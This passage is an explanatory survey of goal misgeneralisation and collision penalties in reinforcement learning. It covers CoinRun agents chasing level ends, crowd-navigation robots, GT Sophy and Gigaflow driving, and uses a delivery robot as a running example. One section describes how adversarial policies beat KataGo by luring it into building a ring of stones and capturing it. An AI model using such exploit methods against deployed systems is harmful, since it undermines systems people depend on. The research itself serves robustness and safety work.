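The two functions agree on everything that happens in the warehouse, so every policy earns the same return under both. Changing the 100 to 10 million changes both columns equally, so no penalty size can distinguish the two functions. The training program uses R_person, so the designers made no mistake in the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

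To solve this, the simulator needs people without vests. Hanging a few empty vests in the warehouse would lower the score of a robot that avoided all vests, because it would waste time on detours, but a robot that avoided only people in vests would still score perfectly.

Some substitutes are harmless. If the robot also loses reward for hitting racks and trolleys, a rule of avoiding everything solid also fits the training, and it would protect the child. The training rewards alone don't determine which of these rules the robot learns. According to Shah and colleagues, it depends on the tendencies of the network and learning algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

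### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learn a substitute goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

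The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had been at the end of the level in all 100,000 training layouts, so the agent had no reason to distinguish the two.

The agent used two networks, a *policy* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated future reward to guide training. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, so a designer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

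In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which were a useful step towards the real goal of opening chests.

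### Lost ability or the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent took in a new environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agent averages the probability of the path over agents with different goals R. p_device averages it over "devices" d, which are simple rules that react to the current observation and have no goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. When reward is low, a larger p_agent means the agent has kept its ability but has the wrong goal, while a larger p_device means it has lost its ability.

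The researchers checked the definition on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led directly to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered from an unfamiliar starting point. In larger environments the sums quickly become impossible to compute, so researchers usually have to judge from the behaviour itself.

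A test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* produced mostly the other kind of failure. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, always with the same layout, then tested them with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. The agents could see the whole grid, including the lava. They gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, so a quick crossing scored well above zero and standing still for all 100 steps scored −100.

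| Learning algorithm | Average return with the bridge moved |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | −72.5 |
| A2C | −78.5 |

Some agents ran straight at the lava, which might look like an attempt to reach the old bridge. Others spent the whole episode bumping into the same wall, which served no goal.

The two experiments probably turned out differently because the lava agents trained on one layout and the CoinRun agents on 100,000. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent needs varied training before it can pursue a wrong goal competently, because with too little variety it memorises a sequence of moves. Adding variety can therefore replace memorisation with competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot trained in a thousand warehouses where everyone wears a bright vest may navigate well in a new place but still hit a child who isn't wearing one.

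### Predicting the substitute

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or that come up more often. It is hard to predict from this which substitute an agent will learn. In one of their mazes, the agent learned to go to a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape.

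Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of them new. The agents generally chose by shape more than by colour. The two studies used different objects and mazes, and either result alone is a poor guide to whether a robot will attend to a vest's colour or a person's outline.

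The agents' choices followed a fairly consistent ranking of the objects. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and report that it works well even for kinds of training it was not fitted to.

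The order of training also mattered. Agents trained to reach one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young did not test whether the same holds for penalties. If it does, retraining the warehouse robot on a street would be riskier than it looks. If most people in the street simulator still wore something bright, the robot's existing response to bright clothing would already earn it most of the reward, and it might learn little about people's shape or movement. Training with a mix of people with and without vests from the start would be safer.

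### How many exceptions training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it in the test, and placing it at random more often helped further. Agents needed more variation in a maze game where they had to find cheese. When they were trained with the cheese somewhere in a region around the top right corner, they kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

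In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

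The penalty in that game was correct, and the agents dodged monsters well. The substitute made them too cautious, but the only consequence was that they collected fewer apples. A substitute for a harm penalty can be too broad or too narrow.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the real goal and the substitute called for different behaviour. When levels were drawn at random, agents in one game learned the real goal once about 1% of levels were of this kind. In the other two games, it took about 10%.

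They also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels separates the goals. Call this share α, and assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere can meet that standard, because it loses at most α. For example, if people without vests appear in 0.5% of episodes and training gets within 1% of the best return, the robot may end up ignoring them.

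Once a few people without vests appear in training, the size of the penalty matters again. A robot that hits all of them loses α times the penalty per episode on average. A larger penalty increases this loss but also makes learning noisier.

More varied training data can backfire if the variation is tied to something else, such as the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied robot arms that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. The researchers trained a real arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they asked for one task with the camera in the other task's position, the arm tended to do the other task, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the arm stopped choosing the task by camera position and succeeded 75% of the time.

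In simulation, however, raising the number of camera positions from two to ten reduced success to zero, because each task now had a position of its own. Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly two such factors are tied together when the data come from two collections with nothing in common:

tie = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of both factors within the two collections, measured in bits. With one task and one camera position in each collection, C is 0 and the tie is 1, so the position reveals the task exactly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each, C is 8 and the tie falls to one third. The formula assumes that the tasks and positions vary independently within each collection, which is what went wrong with the ten positions.

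If the delivery robot's designers added street scenes of children without vests to warehouse scenes of adults in vests, clothing would still be correlated with age and place. The robot might learn to avoid vests and small figures, and then hit an adult visitor in a dark coat. The designers would also need to include scenes with some warehouse workers without vests and some children in vests.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

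If the useful levels are rare, a program can look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ the level and V the average return. Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible.

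In the earlier aisle example, pushing past someone returns −60 and going round returns 36. A robot that has learned to avoid vests goes round a worker in a vest, so its regret is 0. It drives into a child without one, so its regret there is 96, and the program will keep picking that level until the robot changes. If the robot cannot avoid the child, the best possible return is also low, so the regret is small. A search for the lowest return would keep choosing that level.

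Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of levels the program can choose from. Such a policy therefore cannot be pursuing a substitute goal that earns much less than the real one on any of these mixtures. The proof assumes an ideal search.

In practice, the regret-based methods mostly did well. In the game where cheese usually lay in the corner, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one, while random training needed about 10%. The strongest method makes new levels by editing existing ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it learned the right goal at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best return in the game of keys and chests, it did worse than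 random training.

If no training level separated the goals, the search worked only when its edits could create one that did. A search in the warehouse simulator could find the problem with children if it could remove a worker's vest or shrink a worker. The reward also has to be correct in the new levels. If the program subtracts 100 only for hitting figures tagged as workers, the search will measure no regret when the agent hits a child.

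### Keeping several hypotheses open

Another approach is to accept that the training data fit several goals and choose between them later. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game Langosco and colleagues used, with a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The agent first trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It then collected images, without any reward, from 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere. The method compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin.

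A person looked at one image for each function and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also trained a cautious version without the person's choice, with the average of the two functions as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
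| Two hypotheses, averaged | 65.42% |
| Two hypotheses, one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points, and some of that may come from the agent surviving longer. Averaging the two hypotheses gained about 10 points over the first row without any human help, and a single choice by a human added about 6 more. Even then, the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

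For the delivery robot, a cautious version of the method would subtract 100 if the penalty applies under either hypothesis. The robot would then avoid both people and vests, and the only loss would be some detours around coat hooks. But the method needs images from the street before it can tell the hypotheses apart, and it must also propose the right hypothesis. If it proposed only "vests" and "people taller than 1.5 metres", neither would protect a child under that height who wasn't wearing a vest.

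Inverse reward design, an earlier method, treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Newer work uses sets of possible reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of reward functions that correlate well enough with the true one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) studies how an agent can narrow down such a set by asking a person to compare pairs of its possible paths, when some answers may be wrong. A comparison can help the agent distinguish a rule about people from a rule about vests only if someone without a vest appears in it.

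An agent could also ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that this consistently improved results in CoinRun. But when the agent decided whether to ask based on its internal state, it asked only after it had already gone wrong. Their analysis suggests that the network did not represent the coin at all. A robot whose network represented nothing about people except their vests would have the same problem, because it would not recognize a child as unusual.

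### Toy games and real data

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately created a perfect correlation in a small game. In a real warehouse, some people don't wear vests, such as visitors and workers who forget them. Exceptions in 2% of levels changed the CoinRun agents considerably, so one could reasonably expect everyday exceptions like these to keep agents from learning many substitutes for the rule.

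Agents also pick up correlations that nobody planned. In the Atari game *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be following the ball. *Pong* had been a standard test for years, but the substitute became clear only when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

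Blüml and colleagues changed 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Human players did better on 13 of the changed games. Even the most robust of the standard algorithms lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. The researchers had picked these 15 partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures overstate how often agents fail. The results also don't show whether agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal or because they lost the ability to play well.

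Larger datasets have not removed the problem. Xing and colleagues tested three robot policies trained on a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection. Nobody had deliberately added a correlation between tasks and other features to the data, and the researchers could not say exactly which features the policies relied on.

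These studies are good evidence that agents learn substitutes without anyone planning it. They are weak evidence about how often a harm penalty produces a dangerous substitute, because none of them trained a robot with a penalty for hitting people and then removed the people's vests. The *Pong* result suggests an easy test, which is to run the same scene with and without the vest and count the collisions. Designers can repeat the test for height, speed and background, but they will miss substitutes based on features nobody thinks to vary.

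Many robots for crowds have policies that receive only each person's position and speed, so they cannot learn a rule about vests or other clothing. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that worked from lists of objects instead of images. Changes of colour did not affect these agents either, but most of them still did much worse when the objects behaved differently. A delivery robot that receives only position and speed could learn to avoid whatever moves at a steady walking pace along an aisle, and that rule would not cover a child crouching on the pavement to tie a shoe.

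## When people behave in ways training did not include

A robot that recognises every person on the street, and has learned to avoid people rather than vests, can still hit someone who moves unexpectedly. Suppose a child is crossing the delivery robot's path 3 metres ahead, walking at 1 metre per second, while the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. The robot will reach the crossing point in 2 seconds, when the child should be 2 metres past it, so it is sensible to drive straight on. But if the child drops a toy and turns back for it, driving straight on leads to a collision. The robot observes the child several times a second and may still brake, but the later the child turns, the less room it has to stop.

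Some policies receive predicted positions from a separate program, and others learn to anticipate movement themselves. Either way, the predictions are usually based on how people moved in training. Errors grow the further ahead the robot predicts. If it predicts that someone will walk at 1 metre per second and the person runs at 2, the prediction is off by 1 metre after one second and 2 metres after two.

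### Zones that grow after a surprise

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a 12-by-12-metre area among 20 pedestrians, who avoided each other but ignored the robot. The robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 for each metre of progress, and lost 20 for a collision. A separate program predicted each pedestrian's next five positions.

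Their method keeps track of how wrong those predictions have been. For each person, and for each number of steps ahead, it holds an estimate e of the prediction error in metres. Whenever it can compare a prediction with the person's actual position, it updates

e ← e + γ(miss − 0.1),

where miss is 1 if the actual error was larger than e and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.1, e grows by 9 cm after a miss and shrinks by 1 cm otherwise. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss, so the person should be within e of the predicted position about 90% of the time. The method runs three of these estimates with different values of γ and favours the ones that have done best so far.

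The estimates set the size of a zone around each person. The robot intrudes if it comes within 25 cm of a person's current position, or within e of either of the next two predicted positions, after allowing for the size of both bodies. Each step gets a score proportional to the deepest intrusion, and constrained reinforcement learning keeps the average total score near a chosen limit.

Someone who starts to run therefore gets a larger zone, but only after a few predictions have missed. If e is 20 cm and the actual error jumps to half a metre, it takes four misses for e to catch up at γ = 0.1.

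Yao and colleagues compared the full method with a plain learner with the same network and collision penalty but no error estimates or zones. A third robot received the error estimates as observations but was not penalized for entering the zones. They also tested ORCA, an untrained geometric rule that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. The table gives the percentage of trips that ended in a collision.

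| Pedestrians | ORCA | Plain learner | With error estimates | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 27.52% | 7.33% | 5.92% | 2.93% |
| A fifth of them rushing | 34.96% | 25.81% | 23.04% | 12.75% |
| Walking in groups | 46.72% | 28.93% | 16.88% | 5.71% |
| Different walking model | 4.88% | 4.32% | 2.59% | 1.04% |

The rushing pedestrians could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The full method had about half as many collisions as the plain learner in this test, but it still crashed on about one trip in eight. Its collision rate was 4.4 times its rate in the familiar crowd, a larger increase than the plain learner's 3.5-fold rise. With groups, its collision rate doubled, while the plain learner's nearly quadrupled.

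These increases reflect more than unfamiliarity. ORCA had learned nothing from the training crowd, yet its collisions also rose in both tests, so fast or tightly packed people must be harder to avoid. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train another robot among rushing pedestrians and see how many collisions remain.

In the last test, the pedestrians followed a different walking model, and all four controllers did better than in the training crowd. The training pedestrians turned more sharply and came closer to one another, so the new crowd was easier. A designer who tested only this change would have concluded that the plain learner could handle unfamiliar people.

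The error estimates alone helped little with rushing pedestrians, much like Pohland and colleagues' estimate of unpredictability. Most of the improvement in that test came only when the agent was penalized for entering the zones. The quality of the predictions seems to have mattered less. When Yao and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a simple rule that everyone keeps their current velocity, the full method's collision rate was the same with rushing pedestrians and slightly lower with groups.

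Some of the improvement comes from caution. In the training crowd, the full method took 17.5 seconds per successful trip, compared with 12.9 for the plain learner, and its paths were about 25% longer. When the researchers raised the cost limit from 0.4 to 1.2, the trip time fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds and collisions rose from 2.80% to 6.24%. At the loosest limit, the robot was about as fast as the plain learner and had nearly as many collisions. They tested each limit with a single training run and only in the training crowd, so it's unclear how much of the advantage with rushing or grouped pedestrians would remain at equal speed.

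Yao and colleagues state that their method reduces the loss of performance in unfamiliar crowds but does not eliminate it, and that there are too many possible changes to test them all. They also ran the policy on a real robot outdoors and plan larger trials.

### People who do not step aside

The pedestrians in these tests ignored the robot. Yao and colleagues also trained robots among pedestrians who avoided them, and these robots collided on 0.93% of trips in that crowd. When the pedestrians stopped making way, the rate rose to 49.52%. The pedestrians' appearance, speed and number stayed the same, as did the penalty for hitting them.

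In training, the pedestrians had done much of the work of avoiding collisions, so the penalty gave the robot no reason to learn the manoeuvres they were already making. Driving agents that train only with copies of themselves can similarly come to rely on cooperation.

By contrast, robots trained among people who ignored them collided less often in the unfamiliar crowd. Their collision rate was 2.93% among people who ignored them and 0.08% among people who made way, lower than the 0.93% rate of robots trained with cooperative pedestrians.

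Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who walks while looking at a phone. A child chasing a ball would be another. The delivery robot's designers could therefore make some of the simulated workers ignore it, which would be easy and require no model of a child. The robot still wouldn't learn how children run, but it would at least not rely on them to get out of its way.

### Why caution can leave a robot stuck

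A robot that assumes nobody will step aside works well when there is room to go round people, as there was in Yao and colleagues' crowd, which had one pedestrian for every 7 square metres. In a packed station, such a robot may find no way through, even if people would move aside for it.

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes what roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a crowd stops or moves far too cautiously because most of its possible actions look risky.

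Wider safety margins can leave a robot with no path through a crowd. Suppose a robot with a radius of 20 cm has to pass between two people, each with a radius of 30 cm, whose centres are 2 metres apart. Its centre must stay 50 cm from each person's centre to avoid contact, plus a margin e for error. Halfway between them, it is 1 metre from each, so it can pass only if e is at most 50 cm. A larger margin closes the gap, even though there are 1.4 metres of free space and the robot is only 40 cm wide. An unfamiliar crowd makes predictions worse and e larger, and a dense crowd makes the gaps smaller, so a crowd that is both can close every gap.

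A large collision penalty can also make a robot stay put, just as it can keep a car parked. Suppose the safest route through an unusually dense crowd has a 10% risk of a collision. If the only rewards are 10 for arriving and −20 for a collision, the robot does best to go, but if the collision penalty is −200, it does best to stay where it is.

Stopping is often the right choice for a delivery robot, because the parcel can wait until the crowd thins, but it isn't always safe. A robot that stops on a pedestrian crossing may still be there when the lights change, and one that stops in a doorway can block people who need to get out.

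Zhang and colleagues found that their personal-space penalty helped mainly in crowds denser than those in training. They trained with up to 1.8 pedestrians per square metre and tested with up to 2.3, about 17 times the density in Yao and colleagues' tests. They also measured the freezing rate, the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a low threshold. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

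| Controller | 11 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians (more than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.4% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| DS-RNN | 43.6% | 36.2% | 12.0% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 9.8% |

Zhang and colleagues retrained DS-RNN and SARL, two earlier learned methods, on the same range of crowds. Both methods failed on more than half the episodes even with 11 pedestrians, so unfamiliar density does not fully explain their collapse at 21. ORCA, unlike the learned policies, received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. It froze more often as the crowd grew, because in a tight crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies its geometric rule for avoiding collisions.

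The full method's freezing rate stayed below 1% at every density, and the robot reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes. With 21 pedestrians, however, it reached the goal without a collision in only 86.4% of episodes, so in at least 11% it touched someone and kept going. Whether this is better than freezing depends on the robot's weight and speed. A light robot that brushes a commuter's leg may be tolerable, but a loaded delivery robot that keeps moving after it touches a toddler would not be. A low freezing rate is therefore a good sign only if the collision rate is also low.

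The reverse mistake is also possible. Yao and colleagues tested a controller that simply pushes the robot away from nearby people, as if by a force. In the easier crowd, the robot collided on only 6.72% of trips but ran out of time on 81.20%. It travelled about 41 metres per trip, roughly twice as far as the plain learner, because it kept moving away from people.

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes one way to keep a robot from getting stuck, which is to predict where people will walk and mark the areas where the robot would probably freeze or obstruct them, so that it can avoid those areas. Zhang and colleagues' shrinking personal-space penalty also helps keep the robot moving, but it makes the penalty for crowding each person weakest when there are the most people to hurt.

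In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to follow one person through a simulated crowd of 40, and waiting or taking a detour risks losing that person. The researchers set separate limits for following distance, intrusion on other people and closeness to obstacles, and used the same growing zones around people whose movements were hard to predict. In a dense enough crowd, however, no policy can satisfy all three limits.

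### Penalties and opponents in a racing game

Simulated pedestrians follow written rules, but games let researchers put trained agents among real people without danger. The most relevant example is GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Its designers penalised collisions and then raced it against some of the world's best players.

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) found it hard to set the right penalties for collisions. Racing etiquette tolerates small accidental contacts, and human stewards judge who deserves a penalty for the rest. The game reported each contact to the agent but not who was at fault, so the researchers tried several ways of assigning blame and penalising the agent for it. The more precisely they modelled blame, the more aggressively the agent drove, until stewards and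 test drivers considered it much too aggressive. Presumably an agent that is not penalised when the other driver is at fault has little reason to prevent such collisions. The leg-sensing robot, which receives a smaller penalty for collisions it did not cause, might have the same problem.

For the final races, the agent lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. It lost more for hitting a car from behind, by an amount that grew with the square of the difference in speed. These penalties were not enough on the fastest track, but raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid. The researchers instead added a penalty for the kinds of collision that stewards were likely to punish, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. When they removed parts of the collision penalties to test their effect, the agent became notably more aggressive toward other drivers.

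The choice of training opponents also mattered. Many game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, in which copies of the agent control the other players. A human driver may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself is not prepared for this and runs into the back of the human's car. Wurman and colleagues therefore added older versions of the agent and the game's own slower drivers to the training races. An agent trained only against the game's drivers was too aggressive, and one trained against aggressive opponents was no longer competitive.

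Some situations came up only when an opponent created them. If every opponent kept to the right on a straight, the agent would learn to overtake only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the researchers identify the situations most likely to decide a race, and they staged variations of these throughout training. This remedy, like adding rare dangers to a simulator, requires someone to think of the situation first.

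In July 2021, a team of four leading players beat four copies of GT Sophy 86 points to 70. The researchers then improved the training, enlarged the network and chose better opponents to train against, and in October the agents won 104 to 52. The agents still had trouble with people. On the fastest track, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

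The start of that race was the hardest part. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get fairly smoothly through the first chicane, a set of tight bends, but the start was always chaotic with human drivers among them. The researchers tried many reward functions and selected a special policy for the first 2,100 metres. The leading agent still collided with a human driver in the chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered and won.

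The penalties alone also did not determine how the agent behaved. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and a committee chose among them using collision counts, test races and the opinions of test drivers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the baseline agent's penalties, which still include one based on an estimate of fault and another for any contact with a car. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later agent that drives from images. The researchers considered only saved versions that spent less time touching other cars than a human champion did in their worst result. A designer of delivery robots could likewise reject any policy that treats unfamiliar people badly, however well it scored in training.

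### How superhuman Go programs lost

The board game Go is a cleaner test of how trained agents respond to unfamiliar behaviour. A Go program knows the exact position of every stone, and it is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want. When it loses to a strange strategy, the cause cannot be a faulty detector or a badly written reward.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and at 4,096 positions per search it is much stronger than any human. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move,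 which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before it loses the group. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

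KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost never won. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of KataGo, with more training on positions of this kind. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. They then trained a new attacker against each defence. The table gives each attacker's win rate when the defender searched 65,536 positions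 per move.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

Programs trained against a particular attack learned to beat it almost every time, and new attacks became harder to find. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Yet most successful attacks still used a ring of stones, varied in ways a human would barely notice. After many examples, the programs could handle particular rings but apparently had not learned the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. Henry Liu's "seesaw problem" in driving, where a new variant appears after each failure is fixed, looks much the same.

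Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never need to evaluate a large ring correctly. They suggest that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

Pedestrians do not train against a delivery robot to find its weaknesses, so these win rates are a poor guide to how often it would misjudge somebody by chance. KataGo had been public since 2019, with many professional users, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. This suggests that people rarely trigger such failures by accident. Years of ordinary use can also fail to reveal one, so a long record of safe deliveries among adults would not rule out a similar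 weakness with children.

The Go results are not evidence about harm penalties, because KataGo never had one and losing a game of Go doesn't injure anyone. GT Sophy is a closer comparison, since its penalties changed how it drove around people. But those people were expert players who knew they were in a race, and a collision delayed them by a few seconds.

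## Collision penalties in large-scale simulated driving

The best evidence that a simple collision penalty can protect unfamiliar people comes from large-scale simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without showing it any human driving. The policy then outscored the best previous system on each of three public benchmarks, where the road users were unlike those it had trained with.

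### How Gigaflow trains a driver

The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The full training run covered about 9,500 years of driving and took less than 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The agents train by self-play, so the same network controls every road user. The network receives the position, size, heading and speed of the 20 nearest road users, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no images.

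Each road user has a random destination and a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres. The smallest take up about as much space as a pedestrian, though they move by the same rules as cars. Up to 5% of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

An agent earns a reward of 1 for each waypoint or destination it reaches. The penalty for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a weight between 0 and 3. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the same formula. Other terms penalise leaving the road, running red lights and harsh braking. The simulator draws α and most of the other weights at random for each agent and includes them in that agent's input. The network learns to drive carefully when α is high and to take risks when it is low. Agents cannot observe each other's weights, so careful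 agents also have to cope with reckless drivers they cannot identify in advance.

After training, the designers can make the car drive carefully by setting α to 3. The delivery robot's −100 penalty was used only during training, but here the size of the penalty remains an input to the policy and still changes how the car drives. This works only within the range of values used in training, so there is no reason to expect an α of 300 to make the car a hundred times as careful.

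At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty is again only 4. That is lenient judged by its indifference point, but a car can drive far more safely than that point suggests if it loses little reward by being cautious. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so reaching a goal one second later reduces its value by about 0.3%. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, a car gains by waiting a second if that removes a crash risk above about 1 in 1,200. In ordinary traffic, a car that brakes in time loses a second or two and avoids nearly all of the danger, so a penalty of 4 is often enough.

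Dangerous situations are rare, so the training algorithm also discards about 80% of the agents' experience and trains on the rest. The discarded experience is mostly uneventful driving, from which the network would learn almost nothing.

### Tests among unfamiliar road users

| Benchmark | Other road users | Best previous score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Scripted cars and pedestrians, some of whom dart into the road | 88.3 | 94.7 |
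| nuPlan | Rule-based cars and recorded pedestrians, in scenes from four cities | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Rule-based cars that follow the paths of recorded drivers | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The scores combine safety with progress and sometimes comfort. In the recorded scenes, a simple formula controlled how the other cars sped up and braked, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these scenes as tests among human drivers. The nuPlan pedestrians are closer to real people because they followed paths that someone had walked.

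In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 15 and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise and two to other road users running a light. In the other four, a recorded pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or already taking evasive action. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. They were assessing their own system, but even the raw counts are low.

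This is real generalisation, because the policy rarely hit the people in these recordings even though nothing in its training walked like a person. Its inputs probably helped. They contain no clothing or faces, so the network couldn't learn a rule about bright vests. The training boxes also came in every size, so training did little to make the policy treat pedestrians differently from other small moving objects. The policy may have learned to avoid every moving box rather than people in particular, but that substitute is harmless.

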